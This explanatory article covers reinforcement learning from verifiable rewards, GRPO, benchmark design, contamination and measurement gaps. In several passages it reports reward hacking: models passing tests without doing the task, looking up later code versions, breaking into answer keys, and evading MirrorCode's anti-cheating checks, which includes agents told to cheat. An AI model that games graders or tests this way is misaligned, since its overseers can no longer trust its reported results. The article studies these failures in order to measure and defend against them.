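# Why verifiable benchmarks and RLVR training environments go together, and which AI capabilities resist both

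## Benchmarks, graders and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose outcome a program can check. The model attempts a task several times, the program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the successful ones. AI developers widely adopted the method in 2025, first for mathematics and programming and then for office work such as building spreadsheets. Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, rely on the same kind of program, so a good benchmark can usually become a training task. Abilities for which nobody can write such a program, such as coming up with good research ideas, are difficult to test or train this way.

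### Tasks, settings and graders

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. Each task has a prompt that states the goal, a setting in which the model acts, and a grader that scores the attempt. For a school mathematics problem, the setting is nearly empty, since the model only reads a question and writes an answer. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the prompt asks for a bug fix, and the setting is a real code repository as it stood at one moment in its history, with tools for editing and running the code. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, the grader runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The attempt succeeds if all of them pass and fails otherwise. A benchmark like this, whose makers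 set the success condition in advance, is called a pass/fail benchmark (or goalpost benchmark). A model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that succeed.

The grader may be a program, a language model or a person. A program can compare a final number with an answer key, run a test suite or check every step of a formal proof. A program that decides correctness by such a rule is called a verifier. Verifiers are fast and cheap to run, and they normally give the same answer the same verdict, but a flawed rule can produce wrong verdicts. Lambert reports in a 2026 lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, that a format mismatch alone can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. Its official answer is oganesson, but chemists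 expect that element to be solid and reactive, and laboratories have made about five atoms of it.

Essays and conversations have no answer key. When chat models arrived in 2022 and 2023 and test questions became open-ended, testers began using a second language model to grade the answers, often with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. People can also do the grading, as on the public website Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote. Both methods can score work that no rule covers, but the scores are judgements, and another grader might judge differently.

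When a model trains on tasks rather than being tested on them, the setting is usually called a reinforcement learning (RL) environment, but what the term covers varies. Barber and Denain count the grader as part of the task, while Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSched*, count it as part of the environment, along with the tools and the rules for how actions change things. Older reinforcement learning theory also includes the starting situations and the reward in the environment. The broad sense, which covers the setting, its tasks and their graders, is convenient because companies often build and sell them together.

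### From scores to a changed model

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token, and repeating. Because the picking is partly random, the same prompt can lead to a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong answer on the next. RLVR exploits the difference. One round goes like this:

1. The model attempts a task several times, say eight.
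2. The verifier scores each attempt, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program compares each score with the average of the group.
4. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that fix its probabilities, so that attempts above the average become more probable and attempts below it less so.

Nobody needs to show the model a worked solution in any of these steps.

For steps 3 and 4 many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. For a group of G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, attempt number i receives an "advantage":

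A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages of the two passes add up to the same amount as those of the six failures, with the opposite sign, so each pass counts for more when passes are rare. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

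Every token in an attempt then receives that attempt's advantage. Because the verifier checks only the outcome, training also reinforces muddled reasoning that ends in a correct answer. GRPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. To limit these changes, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its old value at once, and a penalty called the KL term grows as the model diverges from a reference copy of itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, uses the same clipping but compares the reward with the output of a second network trained to predict it, which is typically about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory that network would need. Developers have continued to adjust the formula. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), for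 instance, omits the division by the standard deviation, which would change the advantages in the example to +0.75 and −0.25.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that there is then no gradient apart from the KL term, so the rewards don't change the model. This happens often on hard tasks. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 73% of the time. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%.

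Yang and colleagues tested a scheduler that uses past attempts to predict which tasks the model will solve on some attempts and fail on others. It gives half of each training batch to those tasks and fills the other half with tasks from environments that the model has seen little of. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.81 on three tool-use benchmarks after 40 steps, more than it reached at any point in 120 steps with randomly picked tasks. The variety of environments also mattered. In a smaller model, selecting only for tasks with mixed results gave 29.17 on one of the benchmarks, hardly better than the 28.83 from random picking, while the full method gave 31.88.

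### A verifier in place of a reward model

Reinforcement learning for chatbots began with rewards based on human opinion. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank GPT-3's outputs. People could hardly score every attempt in a long training run, so OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that predicts which output a contractor would prefer. It then used PPO to train the main model to score well on that prediction. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

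RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*. In their runs, the function gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and zero for any other. They did not present the idea as wholly new, since earlier researchers had trained models on the models' own correct solutions or on feedback from running code, and some had done much the same for mathematics alone.

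A reward model can score any text, whether a poem or a proof, but it only imitates a person's judgement. Long training against it tends to produce answers that it rates highly but the person would not. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives reward hacking as a main reason for keeping learned reward models out of training on reasoning tasks. The other reason is that retraining them is complicated and takes extra resources. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's and found the results noisier than with the verifier alone. Verifiers also have loopholes. Barber and Denain's interviewees put robustness to reward hacking at the top of their quality criteria, and one described how a model might cheat at a software repair by looking up later versions of the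 code, where the fix already exists.

RLVR and GRPO became popular together and are easy to confuse. RLVR determines where the score comes from, and GRPO is the method the training program uses to learn from that score. Each has been used without the other. *DeepSeekMath* first used GRPO with a learned reward model as the grader, and *Tülu 3* used RLVR with PPO.

### From 30,000 prompts to thousands of environments

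The first widely noticed result came in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. The announcement does not explain how OpenAI computed the reward, but according to Barber and Denain, the company trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers.

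*Tülu 3* followed in November, with public data and code. Its training set had 29,946 prompts. About 7,500 each came from the training portions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and about 15,000 were instructions with checkable constraints. The gains were small. The 8-billion-weight version improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while the 70-billion-weight version stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K.

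Two months later *DeepSeek-R1* reported a much larger effect. DeepSeek took a base model not yet trained on human-written sample answers, gave it problems in mathematics, code and logic, and rewarded it for correct results and for following a simple output format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The two projects differ in base model, algorithm and much else, so comparing them does not show what caused the larger gain. One notable difference is the limit on response length, which was 2,048 tokens for the larger Tülu model and 32,768, later 65,536, for DeepSeek's. The DeepSeek model's responses grew steadily longer during training.

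Other developers quickly imitated R1. Raschka (2025) observes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that essentially every major developer released a reasoning model after it. In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

By then the tasks had spread well beyond problems with numerical answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* used more than 1,800 synthetic environments and 85,000 prompts to train agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes turning proposed code changes from GitHub into repair tasks, and making more by planting bugs in working software. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents a pipeline that generated 1,000 environments with databases for areas such as shopping, travel and finance. Companies also buy environments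 from specialist firms. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a typical task and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, and they cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

There is some evidence that a variety of environments is worth paying for. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) separately varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task, and fitted a curve to each. For an 8-billion-weight model on software tasks, their fits imply that doubling the environments removes about 24% of the error that more environments could ever remove. The corresponding figures are 15% for doubling the tasks and 7% for doubling the attempts. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject they tried, though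 none of the models had more than 14 billion weights. Large developers seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its report on a model from September 2026, DeepSeek claims no new training algorithm for the stage after pretraining and attributes every substantial change to data, tasks and environments.

All of these environments need a grader, and developers have been more careful where no verifier exists. DeepSeek trained R1 against reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them seemed to lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-V3.2* similarly uses rules to grade reasoning and agent tasks, and a language model with a rubric for each prompt to grade the rest. Research taste, the ability to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing and to propose such ideas, has no verifier.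 There is no answer key for ideas, and the experiment that would settle whether an idea was good may take months. This leaves open whether anyone can benchmark a capability that has no verifier, or train a model to have it.

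## Why the same task can serve as a test and as training

Where a verifier does exist, testers and trainers need nearly the same materials:

1. To run a pass/fail benchmark, testers need tasks that every model can start from the same point, and a grader that scores each attempt cheaply and reliably.
2. To run RLVR, developers need tasks that one model can start from the same point many times, and a grader that scores each attempt cheaply and reliably.
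3. Anyone who has built a benchmark of this kind therefore has most of what RLVR requires, and anyone who has built RLVR tasks has most of a benchmark.

A test needs only a training program to be used for training, and that program doesn't depend on the task. GRPO works on a list of scores, whether they come from algebra problems or spreadsheet tasks.

Much of the effort in building a test or a training environment goes into the grader. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that many tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to solve. People can widen this gap by working in advance. Once someone has written the answer key for a mathematics competition or the tests for a piece of software, a program can check any number of answers quickly. Benchmark makers do this work to compare models, and a developer can use the same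 answer key or tests to score millions of attempts by a single model during training.

### Conditions for a trainable task

Wei treats the ability to check solutions as equivalent to the ability to create an RL environment, and lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
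- The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The grader can rank many solutions to one problem, rather than only accept or reject them.

Wei sums this up as "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy gave a shorter list, based on how well an AI can "practice" a task. The task should be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each attempt. Most of this overlaps with Wei's list, but Wei focuses on the grader and leaves out resetting. Resetting can be the harder requirement to meet when a task involves people, because a customer will remember a badly written email, whereas a code repository can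 be restored after each attempt.

Testers want many of the same properties. In another essay, *Successful language model evals*, Wei recommends benchmarks that are easy to run and have almost no grading mistakes. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, was informative, but Wei thinks the work of running it kept it from being widely used. Wei also stopped using Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, once GPT-4's apparent errors were more likely to be mistakes in the answer key. Some of the advice applies only to tests. Wei wants a benchmark to produce a single overall number and to cover a subject that researchers care about, since otherwise they will ignore the results, whereas a training task doesn't have to interest anyone.

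### One bug, used twice

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026). One task, django-10999, concerns how the web framework Django reads negative times from text. It includes a report of the problem with a suggested change, a snapshot of Django's code from before the repair, the repair that Django's developers adopted, and scripts that run the project's tests.

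To test a model, evaluators give it the report and the snapshot. The model reads the code, runs commands and edits files until it submits a patch, which is a list of changed lines. The scripts apply the patch and run the tests. If the patch passes, the model's benchmark score rises by 0.2 percentage points, because this is one of 500 tasks.

To train a model on the same bug, a developer starts eight copies of the snapshot instead of one. The model writes eight patches, and the same scripts score them all. If two pass, a tester would report a pass rate of 25%, while the training program would use the same eight scores to adjust the model's weights. The developer doesn't have to change the bug report, the snapshot or the tests.

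Will Brown, who leads applied research at Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub for environments, regards a test and a training environment as the same object put to different uses. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, he defines an eval, or test, as an environment that people use for measuring but not for training. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) gives the example of WikiSearch, in which a model searches Wikipedia pages to answer questions. A model with 4 billion parameters scored about 55% on it before training and 89% afterwards. Brown does not say whether the model had trained on the questions used for the final score. If it had, the 89% would be weak evidence of how well it answers new ones.

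### Unseen tasks, and many more of them

To avoid that doubt, testers need to hold some tasks back from training. Both sets can come from a single source, as *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) shows. The team collected about 450,000 proposed code changes linked to problem reports on GitHub, and a first filter left about 153,400. A program then tried to build a working copy of each project. It kept a task only if some tests failed before the developers' repair and passed after it, and no other test broke. This produced 21,336 tasks suitable for training. The team picked 294 of them for a benchmark and uses the same process to supply new tasks, since models may already have seen the older ones.

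Other testers keep their tasks secret from the start. According to AfterQuery, a company that sells training data, seven of the eight code repositories in the programming benchmark IDE-Bench were written for it and never published. This took a lot of work, and the benchmark has only 80 tasks.

A test can work with a small number of tasks. For a model that passes half its tasks, the standard error of the score (how much it tends to vary by chance) is about 5.6 percentage points with 80 tasks, 2.2 with 500 and 1.6 with 1,000. Wei recommends at least 1,000 tasks, and adding more beyond that takes a lot of work for little extra precision.

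Training, by contrast, uses tasks up, because a model learns nothing more from a task that it passes on every attempt. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) argues that most public collections of software tasks are built for testing and are too small or too narrow for training, partly because people often check the tasks by hand, which improves quality but limits the number. The paper's automatic pipeline reduced about 580,000 candidates to 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. It kept a task only if three language models agreed that the problem report was clear enough to act on and the test results stayed the same over three runs. The team also released more than 120,000 further tasks with installation instructions. *The ultimate guide to RL environments* reports that MiniMax, a Chinese company, trained its M2.5 model in hundreds of thousands of environments.

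Automatic checks on this scale are weaker than careful human ones. For the first SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to predict human reviewers' judgements of SWE-bench tasks. It agreed with the reviewers 67% of the time on whether a task's tests were sound, and 79% of the time on whether the problem report was clear. Always guessing the most common label for clarity would have been right about 80% of the time, because 329 of the 413 reports in that comparison had that label.

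### More pressure on the grader

Grading mistakes do more damage in training than in a test. According to the blog post *State of Benchmarks*, the developers' fix for the task django-10999 allows a minus sign only at the front of the text, but this restriction is missing from the problem report, so a sensible patch can fail. This matters little in a test, because the flaw lowers a model's score by at most 0.2 points, and the same post cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks contain errors. In training, suppose that seven sensible patches fail and one passes because it happens to include the same restriction. GRPO then gives the passing patch an advantage of +2.65 and makes the other seven less probable.

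Wrong passes are even more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) observes that a verifier gives the same reward to an honest answer and to one the model obtained by breaking into the answer key. If such a trick turned up once in 10,000 attempts, a tester running 500 tasks once each would probably miss it. DeepSeek's 2025 training run made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. In a run of that size, the trick would turn up about 500 times even at a constant rate, and each rewarded success would make it more common. Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, recommends small training runs as part of designing an environment, because some weaknesses appear only once training begins.

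Training also involves too many attempts for the human graders that some tests use. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of the organisation's benchmark builders discuss the Remote Labor Index, a set of roughly a hundred real freelance jobs that people grade by deciding whether the client would probably have accepted the model's work. The builders also praise the International Mathematical Olympiad, where two judges score each proof and Google submitted its model's answers anonymously. A person who spent one minute on each of DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts would need more than 40 years of full-time work. So a test with human graders can't simply become a training environment, though a training environment can usually serve as a test for models that haven't trained in it.

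### Tasks of the right difficulty

Testers like tasks that current models fail because those tasks leave room to measure progress. But GRPO needs a group of attempts that includes both passes and failures, and the chance of getting one depends on the pass rate and the group size.

Let p be the pass rate and G the number of attempts. The attempts are independent, so the chance that all of them pass is p^G, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G. Every other outcome is mixed:

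P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At a pass rate of 2%, for example, eight attempts give 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%, since p^8 is too small to matter. Other values follow in the same way:

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 12% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

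The formula is symmetrical, so a pass rate of 90% gives the same results as 10%.

This explains why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees favoured a threshold of one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model averages one success per group of G attempts, all G fail in about 37% of groups (close to 1/e), and the other 63% or so are mixed. If it succeeds half as often, only about 39% of groups are mixed, and most of the computing on that task is wasted.

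*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and calculates that a task with pass rate p takes 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1 attempts, on average, to produce both a pass and a failure. That is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50% and 100 at 1%. At 1%, a developer needs 229 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing both. In the paper's training run of a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, using groups of eight attempts, the share of attempts that contributed to learning stayed below 60% throughout. Early in training the model failed nearly everything, and by step 1,000, when many tasks had become too easy, the share had dropped to about 20%.

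Li and colleagues argue against discarding hard tasks because the model would lose the chance to turn failures into successes. They kept the total number of attempts fixed and moved some from easy tasks to hard ones, giving particularly hard tasks as many as 93. This improved results on mathematics benchmarks by 2 to 4 points on average. How much the model gains from a mixed group also depends on the task's difficulty. They approximate the gain as proportional to p(1 − p)^2, where p is the model's pass rate on the task, so it is largest when the model passes one time in three.

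*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu et al., 2026) defines a band of useful pass rates using the chance that all attempts in a group succeed or all fail. For instance, if a developer wants at least half of all groups of eight to contain both successes and failures, the band runs from about 8% to 92%. The method gives less weight to successful attempts on tasks outside the band. It scored 9.5 points higher than GRPO on average over five benchmarks, but it also changed several other things, so the band may account for only part of the gain.

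A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept such a task only if a person had solved it without seeing the answer. Another suggested including some tasks at 0% alongside others at 5% and 30%, because the hardest ones become solvable as the model improves. A benchmark that is too hard to train on when it comes out may therefore be good training material for a later model.

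### What developers pay for

Demand for environments seems to come more from training than from benchmarking. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at startups that build environments, at newer labs and at the leading developers. These sources described three uses for an environment: reinforcement learning, benchmarking and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate successful attempts. An employee of one startup estimated the demand for training at 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks. One person's guess is weak evidence, but it is believable because training uses many more tasks. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, a benchmark of 500 tasks would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, while a training set the size of SWE-rebench V2 would cost between $6 million and $64 million.

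Fine-tuning needs fewer attempts at a task, since it can work from a single good one. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers trailing the leaders tend to be more interested in fine-tuning, because a very large reinforcement learning system is hard to build.

Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive use costs about four or five times the normal price. Computing costs help explain why buyers accept this. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that developers spend around $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a bad task can waste more than it cost to buy. Environments that a language model writes automatically are cheaper, averaging about $4 each according to Lee (2026) in *The Training Grounds*, but Lee warns that a weak grader in such an environment will teach the wrong behaviour. Lee thinks the quality of graders,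 rather than price, now holds developers back.

The people who build benchmarks can often build training tasks too. One interviewee thought the best makers of training tasks were probably the people who create benchmarks that others use, and Prime Intellect pays outside programmers to turn prominent benchmarks into environments. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, points out that this overlap can be awkward, because a developer may happen to buy an environment that closely resembles a benchmark someone else has kept hidden.

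### Whether verifier's law is a law

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. According to Wei, nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet every condition on the list except the one about ranking. But Wei also notes that benchmarks without those properties would have had trouble becoming popular, which undermines the evidence. If researchers adopt only tests that are easy to grade, the solved ones will be easy to grade whether or not that helped AI solve them. A fair comparison would need many tasks that are hard to grade, and the history of benchmarks contains few.

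Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* supports this reading. It describes the old recipe for a benchmark as a short, text-only test that was easy to grade and covered a subject where human experts were still ahead of AI. Benchmark makers thus chose easy grading. The article considers this recipe obsolete and suggests relaxing one requirement at a time, so benchmarks that are harder to grade may eventually supply the missing comparison.

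Some evidence already counts against strict proportionality. In the essay on successful benchmarks, Wei recalls that researchers stopped measuring translation and summarisation because language models improved at them faster than good tests could be developed. No simple rule can decide whether a summary is good, so models must have picked up much of this ability in other ways, such as by learning to predict enormous amounts of text before any reinforcement learning.

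Training also requires the model to succeed occasionally, however easy its answers are to check. Neither Wei's five conditions nor Karpathy's three include this requirement. A grader that ranked failed attempts would help when the model never succeeds. Wei suggests averaging pass/fail scores over many examples to produce a continuous reward. The average measures a model more finely, but it doesn't show which of eight failed attempts at one problem came closest.

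*From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, a set of notes on a 2026 talk by Karpathy, attributes what models become good at partly to what developers choose to work on and where the economic value lies. In the notes' example, GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, reportedly because OpenAI had added chess data to the training text. Verifiability can't explain the improvement, since a program could check a chess game equally well before and after. Developers' choices also affect the benchmark record. Lambert observes that popular benchmarks mirror the training goals of their time, so developers were often already working towards the skills that the tests measured.

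"Law" is therefore too strong a word, but the mechanism behind it is sound. Wei explains that fast and accurate checks let a developer make many highly informative updates to a model. That makes a checkable task easier to learn, as long as the model sometimes succeeds at it. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a commentary on the same talk, attributes a similarly modest view to Karpathy, who expects AI to automate nearly everything eventually and thinks verifiability mainly determines the order.

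## What a benchmark score shows once models train on similar tasks

Karpathy (2025) wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* of losing trust in benchmarks that year, mainly because training tasks overlap with the tests. Karpathy argued that benchmarks are verifiable environments almost by construction, so developers can immediately apply RLVR to them or generate synthetic training data that resembles them. Teams end up building training environments close to the tasks in popular benchmarks, which Karpathy described as training on the test set. Their models become very good at those tasks but still fail at others that look no harder.

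The review contains no measurements, and the complaint covers several effects that make a score misleading in different ways:

- The model may have seen the benchmark's own questions or answers during training. Researchers call this contamination.
- The developer may have trained the model on different tasks that closely resemble the test. The score then reflects a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one.
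- The model may have found a way to pass without doing the task, which is reward hacking.
- The model may do everything the grader checks and still produce work that people wouldn't accept.

### Gains that come from how developers run the test

Unequal numbers of attempts explain some reported gains. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that published comparisons often allow the trained model more attempts per problem than the model it started from. Extra attempts produce more correct answers even if training taught the model nothing.

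They retested seven public models with the same grader and matched settings, averaging 32 attempts at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, six of the seven scored lower than their developers had reported, and the average difference across all seven was about 5 points. Open-RS3, a small model, had the largest drop, from 46.7% to 30.9%. The models did better than reported on some other tests, so the errors didn't always inflate the scores. AIME scores are also noisy because the test has only 30 problems, and Wu and colleagues estimate that the random seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points.

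A model can also raise its score by guessing more. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B gave no usable answer to 2,492, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63 unanswered. On the questions both versions attempted, accuracy barely changed (17.4% before and 17.1% after). A benchmark that counts correct answers and ignores wrong ones would still rank the trained version higher. Fine-tuning on written reasoning had a similar effect, leaving 76 questions unanswered. Accuracy can improve too. DeepSeek-R1 attempted more questions than DeepSeek-V3 and was also more accurate on those both attempted (34.6% versus 27.5%).

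### Leaked test items

SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to leaks because its bugs and fixes come from public code that AI developers also train on. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites both unfair tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

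OpenAI looked for unfair tests by having at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. For example, one task fails any patch that lacks a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't mention.

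About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed even if all 362 tasks outside the audit are sound. Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%. A model that solved everything except those 82 tasks would score about 84%. The best published score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

Leaked answers can help a model solve tasks that it otherwise probably couldn't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning includes a note that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

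OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and up to 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorized, while another model checked that GPT-5 didn't reveal too much. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini did so from a task's identifier alone. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect of memorization from the published scores.

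Wu and colleagues tried a simpler check on mathematics benchmarks. They gave models the first 80% of each problem and let them continue the text. On MATH-500, an older public set, Qwen2.5-32B reached the correct final answer for 60% of the problems. On the newer 2025 AIME, it did so for only one problem in 30, or 3.3%. AIME problems are harder, which may explain part of the drop, but the model seems unlikely to have answered so many incomplete MATH-500 problems unless they were in its training data.

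### Practice on look-alike tasks

Testers can prevent leaks by writing new tasks and keeping them secret. But developers can still train on tasks of the same kind, which may raise the score as much as a leak would.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested this with two small Qwen2.5 models and four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one, HeadQA, made of healthcare questions. Each benchmark comes with separate training and test problems. The team used GRPO to train one copy of each model on the training problems and another on the test problems themselves, which would normally count as cheating. They then gave both copies the test. The results for the larger model, which has 7 billion weights, were:

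| Benchmark | Before training | After the training problems | After the test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Chen and colleagues summarise the difference in a measure they call the Oracle Performance Gap:

OPG = (score after the test problems − score after the training problems) / score after the test problems

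For HeadQA, the gap is (75.6 − 75.2) / 75.6, or about 0.5%. Across both models and all four benchmarks, it ranged from −0.8% to 1.1%, so training on the test itself gained almost nothing over ordinary training. This is likely because GRPO only scores the model's own attempts, which makes it a poor way to memorise a test.

The practice set didn't have to be large, either. On MATH, a tenth of the training problems was enough to bring the 7-billion-weight model to 73.6%. On GSM8K, a tenth gave almost no improvement, but half gave most of the improvement that the full set did.

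When the team used supervised fine-tuning instead, the gap was between 5% and 36%. But every model fine-tuned on the training problems scored lower than it had before any training, so this comparison is weak evidence of what competent fine-tuning would do.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can't reliably distinguish further progress, and that a good score on unseen problems no longer proves that a model generalises. But we would also expect a tiny gap if the training worked, just as a student who has learned algebra does as well on a new exam as on last year's paper.

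Their experiment with difficulty levels helps decide between these readings. They split MATH into five levels and trained a separate model on each. The five models had nearly identical average scores, but those trained on hard problems also handled easy ones, while those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. The models had learned real skills that generalized only to a limited extent, and their average scores didn't show this difference.

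Leaks might explain some of the tiny gap, since Wu and colleagues' check suggests that related Qwen models had already seen much of MATH. If the untrained model already knew the test problems, more exposure to them would add little. Chen and colleagues reply that training still improved the scores, but that improvement doesn't rule out leaks. Their better evidence is that the gaps were similarly small for a Llama model and on several non-mathematical benchmarks. All of these models are small, though, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

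Training on a benchmark's official training problems, as *Tülu 3* did, is an accepted method. But it makes models harder to compare, because a lead of a few points may only mean that one developer trained its model more for that test.

### Passing without doing the work

A model that has practised on similar tasks can at least do them, whereas one that has learned to exploit a grader may not be able to. If a benchmark uses the same kind of grader as the training did, a trick that earned rewards in training can also pass the test.

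Karpathy's review describes the reward functions in RLVR as "non-gameable", but people who build benchmarks don't take this for granted. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR released in June 2026, has unusually thorough defences against gaming. A model must rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code, using the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. To pass, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test.

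A model could cheat by calling the original program and returning its output. Epoch AI prevents this by scoring the model's code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program. A model could also write a table of the correct outputs for the tests it has seen, but this fails because about a third of the tests are hidden. To stop models from tampering with the scoring, a program outside their reach compares the outputs. Epoch AI then instructed agents to cheat by any means they could find, and none succeeded.

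This is good evidence that the known loopholes in MirrorCode are closed. It doesn't show how often models cheat on benchmarks with weaker defences, which is hard to measure because a successful hack is recorded as an ordinary pass.

### Code that passes but that nobody would merge

Even when a model doesn't cheat, its code can pass a benchmark's tests and still not be good enough for a software project to accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches from five AI models, including 265 that had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

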